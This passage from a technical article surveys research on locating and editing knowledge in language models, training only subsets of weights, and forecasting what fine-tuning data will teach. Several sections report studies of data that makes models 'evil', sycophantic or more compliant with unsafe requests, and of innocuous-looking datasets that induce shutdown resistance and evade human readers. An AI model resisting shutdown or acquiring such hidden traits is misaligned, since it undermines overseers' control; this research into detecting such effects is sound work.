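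Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered an average of 8.7 points. Besides attention heads, each layer contains an MLP, a small network that processes each position in the text separately. Restoring MLP activations at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

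ROME edits one of these MLPs. It treats the MLP's second weight matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value $Wk$ when it receives a key $k$. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Find the key $k_*$ by running the model on about 50 short texts that end in "Space Needle" and averaging the activations that enter $W$.
2. Find a value $v_*$ by searching for an MLP output that makes the model answer "Paris" but hardly changes how it completes "Space Needle is a".
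3. Change $W$ so that it returns $v_*$ for $k_*$:

$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ describes the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it minimizes the change to other stored values.

In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the false answer more likely than the true one in nearly every case, and in 96% of cases when the prompt was reworded. Meng and colleagues then tried the edit at different layers and token positions. It worked best in the middle layers at the last subject token, the region tracing had identified, and they took this to confirm that the MLPs there store the facts. But they also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. If so, the exact layer a fact traces to should matter little for editing it.

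### Comparing the two fact by fact

Meng and colleagues found this agreement between averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether it held for individual facts. ROME edits layer 6 of the 28-layer GPT-J by default, but many facts trace most strongly to layers 1–3 or 16–20. If tracing shows where to edit, those facts should be harder to change at layer 6.

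Hase and colleagues edited 652 facts that GPT-J predicted correctly, each at nine layers. For every fact and layer, they compared the tracing effect with a rewrite score, which is the rise in the probability of the new answer as a fraction of the largest rise possible. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score (measured by $R^2$), the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

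One reason for the low figure is that ROME hardly ever failed. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. This uniform success also counts against the view that an edit has to be made at the right layer. Scores on reworded prompts varied more, but tracing added little there too, raising $R^2$ from 0.279 to 0.303. The result also held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, localisation by zeroing activations, and the 74 facts that traced to only a few layers.

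Knowing where a fact is stored might help more with erasing it than with overwriting it. Hase and colleagues therefore tried five kinds of edit, each with four methods: ROME, a relative of ROME that spreads the change over several layers, fine-tuning one layer, and fine-tuning five layers. The table uses their example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and gives the most that tracing added to $R^2$ with any of the four methods.

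| Edit | Aim | Most that tracing added to $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.002 |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gives when the name is noised | 0.015 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.003 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 0.011 |
| Fact forcing | Make it answer "Spain" although the name is noised | 0.032 |

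Tracing helped most with fact forcing, the edit that most resembles tracing, since both use the same noised input. Fact forcing has no practical use, and even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

### Where information is and where a change works

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing where a model's activations carry information about a fact during a normal run is a different problem from finding where editing the weights would best change its output.

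Editing one layer can change a behaviour that is computed in another, because each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total. Suppose "Spain" scores 3 points higher than "Sweden", and layer 18 contributes all 3. An edit that makes layer 6 add 5 points for "Sweden" changes the answer without editing layer 18. Hase and colleagues summarise this hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". They find it somewhat surprising, because later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones, and swapping layers badly damages a transformer.

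On this account, the tracing results can still be right about where the information is. They also had some practical value, since they drew attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. But researchers commonly validate a localisation by editing the part they have identified, and a successful edit there confirms very little if it would also have succeeded in many other places.

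### Editing at random locations

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this kind of validation on truthfulness. They started from an existing method, inference-time intervention, which trains a probe on each of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads to separate true answers from false ones. The method selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and shifts each head's activations by the average difference between its activations on true and false answers. This made the model's answers more truthful while keeping them informative. Doing the same at 16 random heads usually had no noticeable effect, and the difference between the selected and random heads was statistically significant ($p=1.6\times10^{-8}$).

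This looks like good evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness. But the probes and the edits used the same activations. A head with a poor probe also gets a noisy direction to add, so the random heads may have failed because they received bad edits. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads, by training the model to prefer true answers while allowing changes only at the chosen heads $S$:

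$$r_{\text{new}}=r+\langle a,o\rangle\sum_{h\in S}W_h b_h$$

Here $r$ is the layer's normal result, $o$ contains the outputs of all its heads, and $W_h$ is the matrix through which head $h$ adds to the running total. Training finds the vectors $b_h$, which set the direction of the edit, and $a$, which sets its strength for each input.

Editing the 16 selected heads this way worked about as well as fine-tuning all the heads' output matrices, but editing 16 random heads often did too. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched full fine-tuning, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If the same proportion held across the model, about 213 of its 1,024 heads would individually match full fine-tuning, so that result could hardly identify where the model represents truth.

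The edits are less local than they appear. Their strength $\langle a,o\rangle$ depends on the outputs of every head in the layer, so an edit at one head can use information from the other heads. The study also covers only one behaviour in one model, but one clear counterexample shows that a successful edit is not sufficient evidence for a localisation. The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers instead of what it writes. Wang and Veitch think these heads could matter for what the model "knows", but they don't regard that as established.

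### When location does help

Location seems to matter more for unlearning, which aims to remove specific knowledge from a trained model and leave the rest intact. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) tested this by removing knowledge of particular people from models that process images and text. Training only the MLP layers with the largest tracing effects removed much of this knowledge and preserved the rest. Training middle-ranked layers removed too little, while training random or bottom-ranked layers removed the target knowledge only by damaging other knowledge too. Tracing therefore succeeded in identifying which MLP layers to train. However, attention layers also had a strong tracing peak, and training them removed almost nothing, so the researchers needed other analyses as well to choose MLPs over attention layers.

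*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) suggests why knowledge might be a favourable case. The MLP circuits that hold factual knowledge tend to stay where they are during further training, so a map of the model made beforehand remains usable. Skills that depend mainly on attention may move. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes targeting the MLPs that look up a fact rather than the components with the largest effect on the output, because an attacker might find another way to extract a fact that the model still looks up.

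Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, which is an obstacle for all this work. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by choosing the location themselves. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people, divided into six groups, and let the text about each group change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied existing unlearning methods and checked whether these had changed the right weights. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the method perfectly separated the right weights from the others.

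For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, while a method given the true location scored 0.915. Yet judging by its answers, the model forgot nearly as much with the first method as with the second. Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on other people's details and prompted them repeatedly for the deleted addresses. The model edited at the true location revealed the fewest. So a method can appear to work, judging by the model's outputs, while mostly missing the location, and editing the right location may make the removal last.

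This advantage disappeared for phone numbers and driver's licences, where the best existing method resisted the attack equally well. The two methods also differed in training objective as well as location. Boglioni and colleagues had forced the model to keep each group's details in a small set of weights, whereas ordinary training may spread them much more widely.

### Swapping weights between two models

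When a model has learned something through fine-tuning, researchers can ask which of the changed weights carry it. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, answered this by grafting, which copies some weights from the fine-tuned model into the original one:

1. Take the weights before fine-tuning, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$, and after it, $\theta_{\text{ft}}$.
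2. Choose a mask $\gamma$ with a 1 for each weight to copy and a 0 for each weight to leave alone.
3. Build the grafted model, $\theta_{\text{graft}}=\gamma\odot\theta_{\text{ft}}+(1-\gamma)\odot\theta_{\text{pre}}$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.
4. Measure its performance on the task without any further training, and adjust the mask to keep performance high with as few copied weights as possible.

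RoBERTa-base, a small language model, was fine-tuned on 13 classification tasks. Copying at most 0.01% of the fine-tuned weights, fewer than 8,500, into the original model recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Copying the same number of weights, but choosing those that had changed most, worked much worse, so a large change in a weight is a poor sign of its importance.

How the model was trained affected whether such a small set existed. Models fine-tuned with SGD had one, but models fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW had one only if training also penalised the total movement of the weights. When models were fine-tuned with AdamW on several tasks at once, small sets appeared without the penalty. A skill's location therefore depends partly on the training procedure, so a localisation found in one run may not hold in a run with a different optimiser.

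In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) choose at each token which components use the fine-tuned weights and which use the original ones. Activation patching separates these components less cleanly, because replacing an activation also replaces everything that earlier layers put into it. Grafting keeps the incoming information and changes only what the component does with it.

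One study fine-tuned four models on invented facts about which actors appeared together in films, then gave them the first actor and asked for the second. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer, with the original weights elsewhere, restored nearly all of the fine-tuned performance. Using the fine-tuned weights everywhere except those two places restored almost none of it. In some cases one of the two places was enough. The model can add the new fact to its representation of the actor as it processes the name, or retrieve the fact just before answering.

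Gemma fine-tuned on 20 Wikipedia articles about new films showed a similar but weaker pattern. Grafted models sometimes put most of their probability on common words like "the", perhaps because mixing the weights had disrupted them. In the post *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, a contributor to this work warns that a finer intervention is not necessarily more valid.

### Training only the located weights

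Even if 0.01% of the changed weights are enough to carry a skill, the graft does not show that training only those weights would have produced the same model. The copied values come from a run in which every weight could change. If the other weights had been frozen, these weights would have received different gradients.

The two-weight model from earlier, which learns to output $w_1+w_2=1$ from a start at zero, can illustrate this. Suppose its output is now $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, it is trained on an example where both features are 1, and any output above 0.4 counts as a "yes". Full training sets each weight to 0.5. Grafting $w_1$ alone gives 0.5 on the training example, still a "yes", so $w_1$ is sufficient. Training $w_1$ alone sets it to 1, which also gives a "yes". But on a new input with $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=0$, the fully trained and grafted models output 0.25, a "no", while the model with only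 $w_1$ trained outputs 0.5, a "yes".

Panigrahi and colleagues found a similar difference when they started again from the original model and trained only the weights they had located. Accuracy on the original tasks was close to that of full fine-tuning, for example 87.4% compared with 88.0% at judging whether a sentence answers a question. They then tested the models on a different task, judging whether one statement contradicts or follows from another. The grafted model scored 80.1% on one dataset and the retrained model 66.4%, though the retrained scores varied a lot between runs. On transfers between sets of reviews, the two models scored almost the same.

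Parameters that make a poor graft can still be good ones to train. Copying only the bias terms, the constants that a network adds to its weighted sums, did not transfer the skills, yet an existing method that trains only these terms nearly matched full fine-tuning on the original tasks. The biases contribute little in full fine-tuning, but they can contribute much more when they are the only parameters trained.

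The closest match between full and restricted training comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards or preferences instead of example answers. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning typically changes only 5% to 30% of the weights. They recorded which weights had changed, returned to the starting model and trained only those weights. The share of weights that ended up the same as after full training was 94.0% with one algorithm and 90.5% with another. Average test scores rose by about two points.

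Here the location of the changes did predict the result of a new training run. But the mask included every weight that had measurably changed, so freezing the rest prevented very little. This is a much easier test than training only a small set of weights chosen because they suffice, and one can make the mask only after finishing the full run. The mask would also be of little use for SFT, which left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged in the models Mukherjee and colleagues examined.

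Training only a chosen subset of a model's weights can work even if those weights are not special. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a random 1% of the weights in small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and sorting problems. They tried 20 random selections with almost no overlap, and nearly all matched or beat full training. Performance collapsed only when they trained about 0.01% of the weights or fewer. They also cite work by Xu and Zhang in which supervised fine-tuning on language tasks succeeded with a random 0.001% of the weights, a tenth of the share that Panigrahi and colleagues located.

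Mukherjee and colleagues had found that runs with different random seeds changed many of the same weights, with an overlap of about 60% where chance would give 37%. Training therefore tends to change the same weights, but changing those particular weights may not be necessary. Training a random selection of weights needed a learning rate 100 times higher than full training and collapsed more often, so the two were not fully interchangeable. Training only the first or last layer also worked less well than training a random 1% of weights across the whole model. A developer who gets good results from training the 1% of weights picked out by localisation should therefore compare them with results from a random 1%, tuning the learning rate separately for each, before crediting the localisation.

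## Can a model's internal representations predict what a dataset will teach it?

An influence function needs a measure of behaviour, and researchers usually choose the loss on a query. To study a habit like validating feelings this way, they have to pick sentences that show it, and the wording of those sentences affects the scores. But the formula works with any differentiable function of the parameters, including internal quantities such as how strongly the activations point in a direction associated with a trait, or how well one attention head performs its function. Several recent methods score training data by its effect on an internal quantity like these.

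These scores predict behaviour only if the data changes the internal quantity as expected and that change affects the behaviour. But some of the scores require only the model as it is before fine-tuning, so a developer could use them to forecast what a dataset will do without training on it.

### Projecting a dataset onto a trait

Persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. A common way to find such a direction is to collect responses that show the trait and neutral responses, and subtract the average activations at some layer:

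$$v=\bar a_{\text{trait}}-\bar a_{\text{neutral}}$$

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) found directions for cheerfulness, overconfidence and other traits this way, using responses that another language model wrote.

The forecast compares the training data with what the model already does. For a training example with prompt $x$ and response $y$, the model first writes its own response $y'$ to the same prompt. The score is the difference between the two responses along the trait direction:

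$$v\cdot\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big]$$

A positive score means the training response shows more of the trait than the model's own response. Averaging the scores gives a forecast for the whole dataset.

Subtracting the model's own response can reverse which of two datasets is expected to change the model more. Suppose the responses in one dataset have an average projection of 3 on a direction for validating feelings, and the model's own responses to those prompts average 2.9. In another dataset, the averages are 1 and −0.5. The first dataset contains much more validation but scores only 0.1, while the second scores 1.5. The second should change the model more, because the model already answers much like the responses in the first.

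So far this is only an association between a dataset and a direction. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Anthropic researchers showed the projection can identify fine-tuning data that will give a model a trait. Kowal and colleagues also derived the projection from an influence function and worked out what it omits.

### From an influence function to a projection

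Concept Influence takes the ordinary influence function and uses the activation along $v$ as the behaviour measure. With $q$ for a test query, the score of a training example $z$ is

$$I_v(z)=-\nabla_\theta\big[v\cdot a(q;\hat\theta)\big]^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

This estimates how much more strongly the trait direction would activate on $q$ if $z$ had slightly more weight. Kowal and colleagues then simplify it in four steps:

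1. Replace $H^{-1}$ with the identity matrix, as gradient similarity does.
2. Let $J_q$ and $J_z$ be the derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters on the query and on the training example. The score now contains the product $J_qJ_z^\top$, which describes how learning from $z$ changes the activations on $q$. Replacing this product with the identity matrix leaves $-v\cdot\nabla_a\ell(z)$.
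3. Assume that reducing the loss moves the activation from the model's own response towards the training response. The score becomes the projection difference above.
4. To save more time, drop the model's own response. This leaves $v\cdot a(x,y)$, which they call the vector filter.

The second step loses the most, because it discards the product that represents generalisation from one kind of text to another. The query appears only in $J_q$, so after this step a document gets the same score whatever the model is asked. The third step is closer to an analogy than a derivation, since nothing guarantees that the gradient points that way. We therefore expect projections to work when the training data openly shows a trait, and to do worse when a model learns the trait from data that doesn't resemble it.

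Kowal and colleagues' retraining experiments mostly fit this expectation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each made up of half ordinary examples and half bad examples of one kind: extreme political opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, or wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers ranked the examples by their influence on an "evil" direction, removed either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring ones, and retrained. Another language model then graded how evil the new model's answers were.

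Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless examples better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Projections were competitive on opinions and medical advice, where the bad examples look bad in much the same way as the test answers. They were less reliable on the mathematics problems, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. Incorrect mathematics doesn't resemble evil answers, even though training on many incorrect solutions can make a model give evil answers. For sycophancy, the projection difference worked best on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting the model's own response helped there because the model was already somewhat sycophantic.

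Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples sometimes produced a more evil model than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report an evil score of about 10% with the selected examples, compared with about 1% with the full dataset.

The cheaper methods need less time and fewer ingredients:

| Method | What it requires | Time to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
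| Vector filter | The starting model | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | The starting model and its own response to each prompt | 142 seconds |
| Concept Influence | The fine-tuned model, gradients and an inverse Hessian | 1,170 seconds |
| Ordinary influence function | The fine-tuned model, gradients and an inverse Hessian | 1,161 seconds |

The times for the last two exclude preparing the inverse Hessian. In these experiments, Concept Influence used the fine-tuned model's most evil answers as its queries, so it did not forecast the effects of fine-tuning. A developer would have to train the model once before using the method to choose data for the next run.

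To see why the two gradient methods differ, Kowal and colleagues grouped the training data with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. One of the fine-tuned model's answers recommended violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. For this answer, ordinary influence functions gave high scores to groups of documents about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence gave high scores to groups about criminality and conspiracy theories. Removing whole groups and retraining changed the evil score more when the groups were selected with Concept Influence than with ordinary influence functions.

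These datasets are favourable cases. So is Rosser and Lee's mixture with financial advice, where probes also worked well, although they failed for most of OLMo's ordinary habits. Kowal and colleagues also tried one ordinary dataset, OpenAssistant's human-written conversations. Training Qwen2-7B on all of it raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same benchmark score with an evil score of 0.8. The lower evil score may come partly from training on less data, because the evil score tended to rise with the amount of data.

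### Forecasts checked against the trained model

Bhalla and colleagues forecast the effects of preference training, which uses pairs of responses to teach a model to prefer the chosen one over the rejected one. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were more active in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones in Dolci, a public dataset from OLMo's developers. They then trained Llama 3.1-8B on the pairs and measured how the same features changed in its answers.

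Forecasts about features across the whole dataset had an $R^2$ of 0.9. Forecasts about particular kinds of prompt, such as that the model would agree more with speculative physics theories, were less accurate, with an $R^2$ of 0.58. Many of those kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data. The method also detected a side effect. Many of the chosen responses complied with unsafe requests, and the model did worse on a safety test after training.

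This is relatively easy to forecast because preference training directly makes chosen responses more likely than rejected ones, so a feature found more often in the chosen responses should become more common. Bhalla and colleagues also measured the forecast and the outcome with the same features, on prompts from the same dataset. The high correlation is therefore little evidence that the method can predict traits that appear far outside the training data.

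Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, attempted something harder. They used datasets that give a model a preference, such as a liking for pandas, although no example mentions the preferred thing. Their method averages the starting model's activations over the dataset and adds this average $\bar h$ to the model's activations while it answers a test question:

$$\tilde a=a+\alpha\bar h$$

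The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the dataset carries a hidden preference for pandas, the altered model should name the panda more often as its favourite animal. For Qwen3-14B, the share of answers naming each item was:

| Item | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
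| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The forecast for Reagan was in the right direction but missed almost all of the effect. A higher strength would not have fixed this. When Wang and colleagues varied the strength, the share of answers naming Reagan peaked at about 21% and then fell as the model began to produce repetitive nonsense.

The New York forecast was wrong even about the direction. Fine-tuning on a comparison dataset without the hidden preference also lowered the share, to 0.8%, so most of the fall probably came from fine-tuning in general rather than from the preference. This effect did not show up in the dataset's average activation.

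Even the close matches are less impressive than they look, because Wang and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 8 and used the best result as their prediction. A developer who had not yet trained the model would have no obvious way to tell which strength was best.

### Reading the data instead

Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to read the same datasets, and it detected none of the preferences. But people and language models had already removed every example that seemed related to the preferred thing, which left little for a reader to find. The result doesn't show how internal methods would compare with a good reader on ordinary data.

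In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested predictions on over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a certain model on a certain dataset would significantly increase a certain failure, such as deception. Frontier models that only read a sample of the data and gave a probability had ROC-AUC scores between 0.48 and 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5.

A more structured approach reached 0.801 on models and datasets it had not seen. One language model searches the dataset and reports its harmful patterns, and a reader rates how coherently these patterns push towards each failure. A simple statistical model then combines the ratings with how common the failure is in general and how often the target model already shows it. The most useful rating was the dataset's strongest push towards any failure, whether or not that was the failure being predicted. Emergent misalignment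 would explain this.

This approach needs the target model's answers but not its activations. Chen and colleagues did not run activation-based forecasts on the same questions, partly because many of their test models are proprietary, so it isn't clear which approach is better. Their test for failures, which used multiple-choice questions, also has limits. When they used the ratings to filter ordinary training data, the models usually did better on those questions but did not clearly improve in simulated conversations.

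Reading a dataset can also fail to reveal what it will teach. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched for such cases automatically and produced 6,575 small datasets that each increase one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. Many look like ordinary training data. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

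In 63% of trials, machine-learning researchers who read a selection of the datasets named a behaviour that the data induced. Guessing would have given 50%, because many datasets induce several behaviours. A version of GPT-5.6 scored 86%, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the selected datasets induced. When only the behaviour that Ye and colleagues had aimed for counted as correct, people scored 21% and the model 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. These figures shouldn't be taken as typical, because Ye and colleagues designed their search to favour datasets that fool readers. Some of the side effects also did not reappear when they trained on the same data again.

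Ye and colleagues found the datasets using only Qwen3-1.7B, but 72% of them had the intended effect on all five other models they tried, so most side effects seem to depend more on the data than on the particular model. Of the datasets that no automated reader got right, only 53% had the intended effect on all five. If reading the data fails most often where the individual model matters more, the model's internal representations may help predict the effect in those cases. They did not test any internal method on these datasets.

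### The data behind an induction head

The internal quantity can be the performance of a single component instead of a trait direction. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) mainly studied which training data causes induction heads to form. Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "Anne Smith" appeared earlier in a text and "Anne" appears again, an induction head makes "Smith" more likely.

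Their behaviour measure $f$ uses random sequences of tokens that repeat, and records how much the head itself adds to the logit of the correct next token. They then restrict the influence function to the head's own weights $\theta_h$:

$$I(z)=-\nabla_{\theta_h}f(\hat\theta)^\top H_h^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_h}\ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

$H_h$ is the part of the Hessian for those weights, approximated with EK-FAC. Leaving out the other weights takes much less computation but misses indirect effects. For example, an induction head relies on an earlier head that tracks which token came before. A document that improves only this earlier head would get no credit, although it would help the induction head in a real training run.

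Chen, Luo and Pan tested the scores by retraining four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They concentrated on the period when the head normally forms. For the smallest model's induction head, this was steps 1,000 to 1,999, during which it trained on about a million samples. They selected at most 10% of the samples, those with the highest scores, and made two kinds of change:

- **Deletion.** They masked the gradients of the selected samples, so the model learned nothing from them.
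- **Duplication.** They inserted extra copies of the selected samples at a chosen point in training.

As controls, they deleted or duplicated the same number of randomly chosen samples. They tracked the head by measuring its attention to the correct earlier position in a repeated sequence.

Deleting the selected samples suppressed or delayed the head in all four models, and duplicating them made it form sooner. The random changes had little effect. Previous-token heads, the earlier heads that induction heads rely on, responded the same way. The scores had therefore identified data that affected how these heads developed.

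Many of the highest-scoring samples were repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX, database entries and strings of meaningless repeated characters. Adding other samples with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens had a weaker effect, so repetition of short sequences wasn't the whole explanation. Samples with high scores for one induction head also affected the other induction heads much more than they affected unrelated heads.

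### When the head formed, or whether it formed

Models trained without the selected samples eventually reached scores similar to those of models trained with the samples duplicated, so the change to the data affected only when the head formed. Chen, Luo and Pan nevertheless conclude from the deletions that the samples are necessary for the head to develop.

A simple model shows how both results can hold. Suppose a head forms after 1,000 units of useful signal, and the full dataset supplies one unit per step. In Chen, Luo and Pan's data, the top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. If deleting those samples halves the signal per step, the head forms at step 2,000 instead of step 1,000. A researcher would then see a large effect at step 1,500 but none at step 3,000. Influence scores can therefore predict the speed of learning accurately but the finished model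 poorly.

Two further experiments count against the claim that particular samples are necessary. Chen, Luo and Pan replaced the high-scoring samples from one part of training with high-scoring samples from other parts, and these worked too. They also masked a random 95% of all the samples in the period, and the head continued to develop. They describe the head's formation as a collective property of the training data, which fits the evidence better than their claim of necessity.

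Repetitive text in general might still be necessary. The masking experiment doesn't rule this out, because a random 5% of the samples would still include some of it. Testing this would require removing all such text and training to the end. The duplication experiment also doesn't show that the selected samples are sufficient to produce the head, because Chen, Luo and Pan added the copies to an otherwise normal dataset.

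They did test whether a kind of data, rather than particular samples, makes the head form earlier. A language model described the patterns in the smallest model's 2,000 highest-scoring samples and wrote programs to generate similar text. Adding this synthetic text raised the head's score at the end of the formation period by 10% to 16% in all four models, for example from 0.432 to 0.485 in the smallest. Because the score was measured at that point, the head may again have formed earlier rather than become permanently stronger. *Patterning* (2026) instead starts with a desired form of generalisation and looks for training data that would produce it. It reports that reweighting data by how strongly a model's internal structures respond to it changes those structures predictably.

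The value of such a prediction to a developer depends on when training stops. Data that makes a useful component develop sooner could save compute or matter in a short run. But deleting data to keep a fully trained model from developing a component would have failed here. The four models are also very small. Chen, Luo and Pan computed scores for OLMo models with up to 7 billion parameters, but did not retrain them. Even at 160 million parameters, changing the data weakened some heads and strengthened others, so the score for one head may not predict what happens to the ability that head supports.

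### Does the head explain in-context learning?

Researchers have long suspected that induction heads help models with in-context learning, the use of earlier text in a prompt to predict later text better. Chen, Luo and Pan measured in-context learning by subtracting the average loss on the first 50 tokens of a text from the loss on token 500. If the loss falls from 4.0 to 3.2, the score is −0.8, and a more negative score means better in-context learning.

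The timing of in-context learning shifted with that of the induction heads. It improved sooner when the researchers duplicated the selected samples and later when they deleted them. This is stronger evidence than observing that the two tend to appear together, because the researchers changed the data themselves.

However, the result doesn't show that the head caused the improvement. The influence score covers only the head's weights, but training on the selected samples changes all the weights. Repetitive text could improve in-context learning through other components and strengthen the induction head at the same time. Chen, Luo and Pan acknowledge that such hidden common causes remain possible. They also cite work by Crosbie and Shutova in which ablating induction heads made trained models worse at learning from examples in the prompt, so the heads seem to contribute once a model is trained.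 To find out whether a model needs them to acquire the ability, researchers would have to suppress the heads during training and leave the data unchanged.

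## What happens when activations are altered while a model is learning?

Ablating a component of a finished model shows how much the model relies on it, but not whether the model could have learned to do without it. To find out, researchers can make the same change at every step of training:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z_t;\theta_t,\,h\leftarrow\tilde h)$$

The notation $h\leftarrow\tilde h$ means that an altered activation replaces the normal one before the later layers run. Training then computes each gradient on the altered model, so the weights can adapt to the change. In the two-weight model, for example, the second weight adapted when the first head was missing from the start.

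This experiment tests the effect of changing the training procedure while keeping the documents the same. A developer choosing data needs a further argument to apply the result to a change in the documents.

### Clamping the parts of an induction head

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, clamped activations, holding them at chosen values throughout training. They gave small transformers two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image that matched one of the first two. The task was to give the matching label. The researchers reassigned the labels at random in every sequence, so a model had to look back at the earlier pairs, as an induction head does.

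The model first learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence, so its accuracy stayed at about 50% for a while. It then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Ablating the strongest induction head in the finished model lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, because weaker heads could do the same work. Models trained with a single second-layer head active also reached near-perfect accuracy, but later. The extra heads therefore sped up learning but weren't necessary for it.

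To explain the sudden improvement, Singh and colleagues divided the computation into three parts:

- **Looking back.** A head in the first layer copies information about each image to the position of its label.
- **Matching.** A head in the second layer finds the label whose image matches the third one.
- **Copying.** The same head passes that label to the output.

To isolate copying, researchers fixed the second-layer head's attention on the correct label, so the model only had to learn to output that label. To remove copying, they used the head's attention scores for the two labels as the model's output. When the model learned each part with everything else clamped, the loss fell smoothly for copying and almost smoothly for matching.

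A product of three numbers shows why parts that each learn smoothly on their own can produce a sudden improvement when they learn together. Suppose the output is $abc$, the loss is $\tfrac12(abc-1)^2$, and all three numbers start at 0.1. The gradient for $a$ is $(abc-1)\,bc$, or about −0.01, so $a$ hardly changes until $b$ and $c$ have grown. If we clamp $b$ and $c$ at 1, the gradient starts at −0.9 and $a$ begins improving immediately.

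The clamped runs also explained why adding more image classes or more labels delayed the sudden improvement. More classes slowed only matching, and more labels slowed only copying. Because the isolated parts learn much faster than the whole model, Singh and colleagues suggest that clamped runs could show how a change of data affects learning without a full training run. So far they have used them to explain delays they measured in full runs, which is easier than forecasting new ones.

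When Singh and colleagues corrected the head's attention in each saved checkpoint from an ordinary run and measured the loss, copying also seemed to emerge suddenly. In ordinary training, copying has little chance to improve before the other parts work. Only clamping throughout training showed that copying could be learned smoothly by itself.

These models had two layers and trained in about seven minutes on a laptop. The method also requires researchers to know the parts of a computation well enough to supply a perfect version of each, which they can't yet do for most behaviours of a large language model.

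### Suppressing syntactic attention

A penalty can discourage a mechanism without fixing its activations exactly. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, used one on BERT, which learns to fill in masked words. Some of BERT's attention heads come to focus on a word's grammatical neighbours, such as the object of a verb. This syntactic attention appears abruptly during training, and the model's grammar improves shortly afterwards. To test whether the first causes the second, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

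$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{masked words}}+\lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\in D(i)}\gamma(i,j)$$

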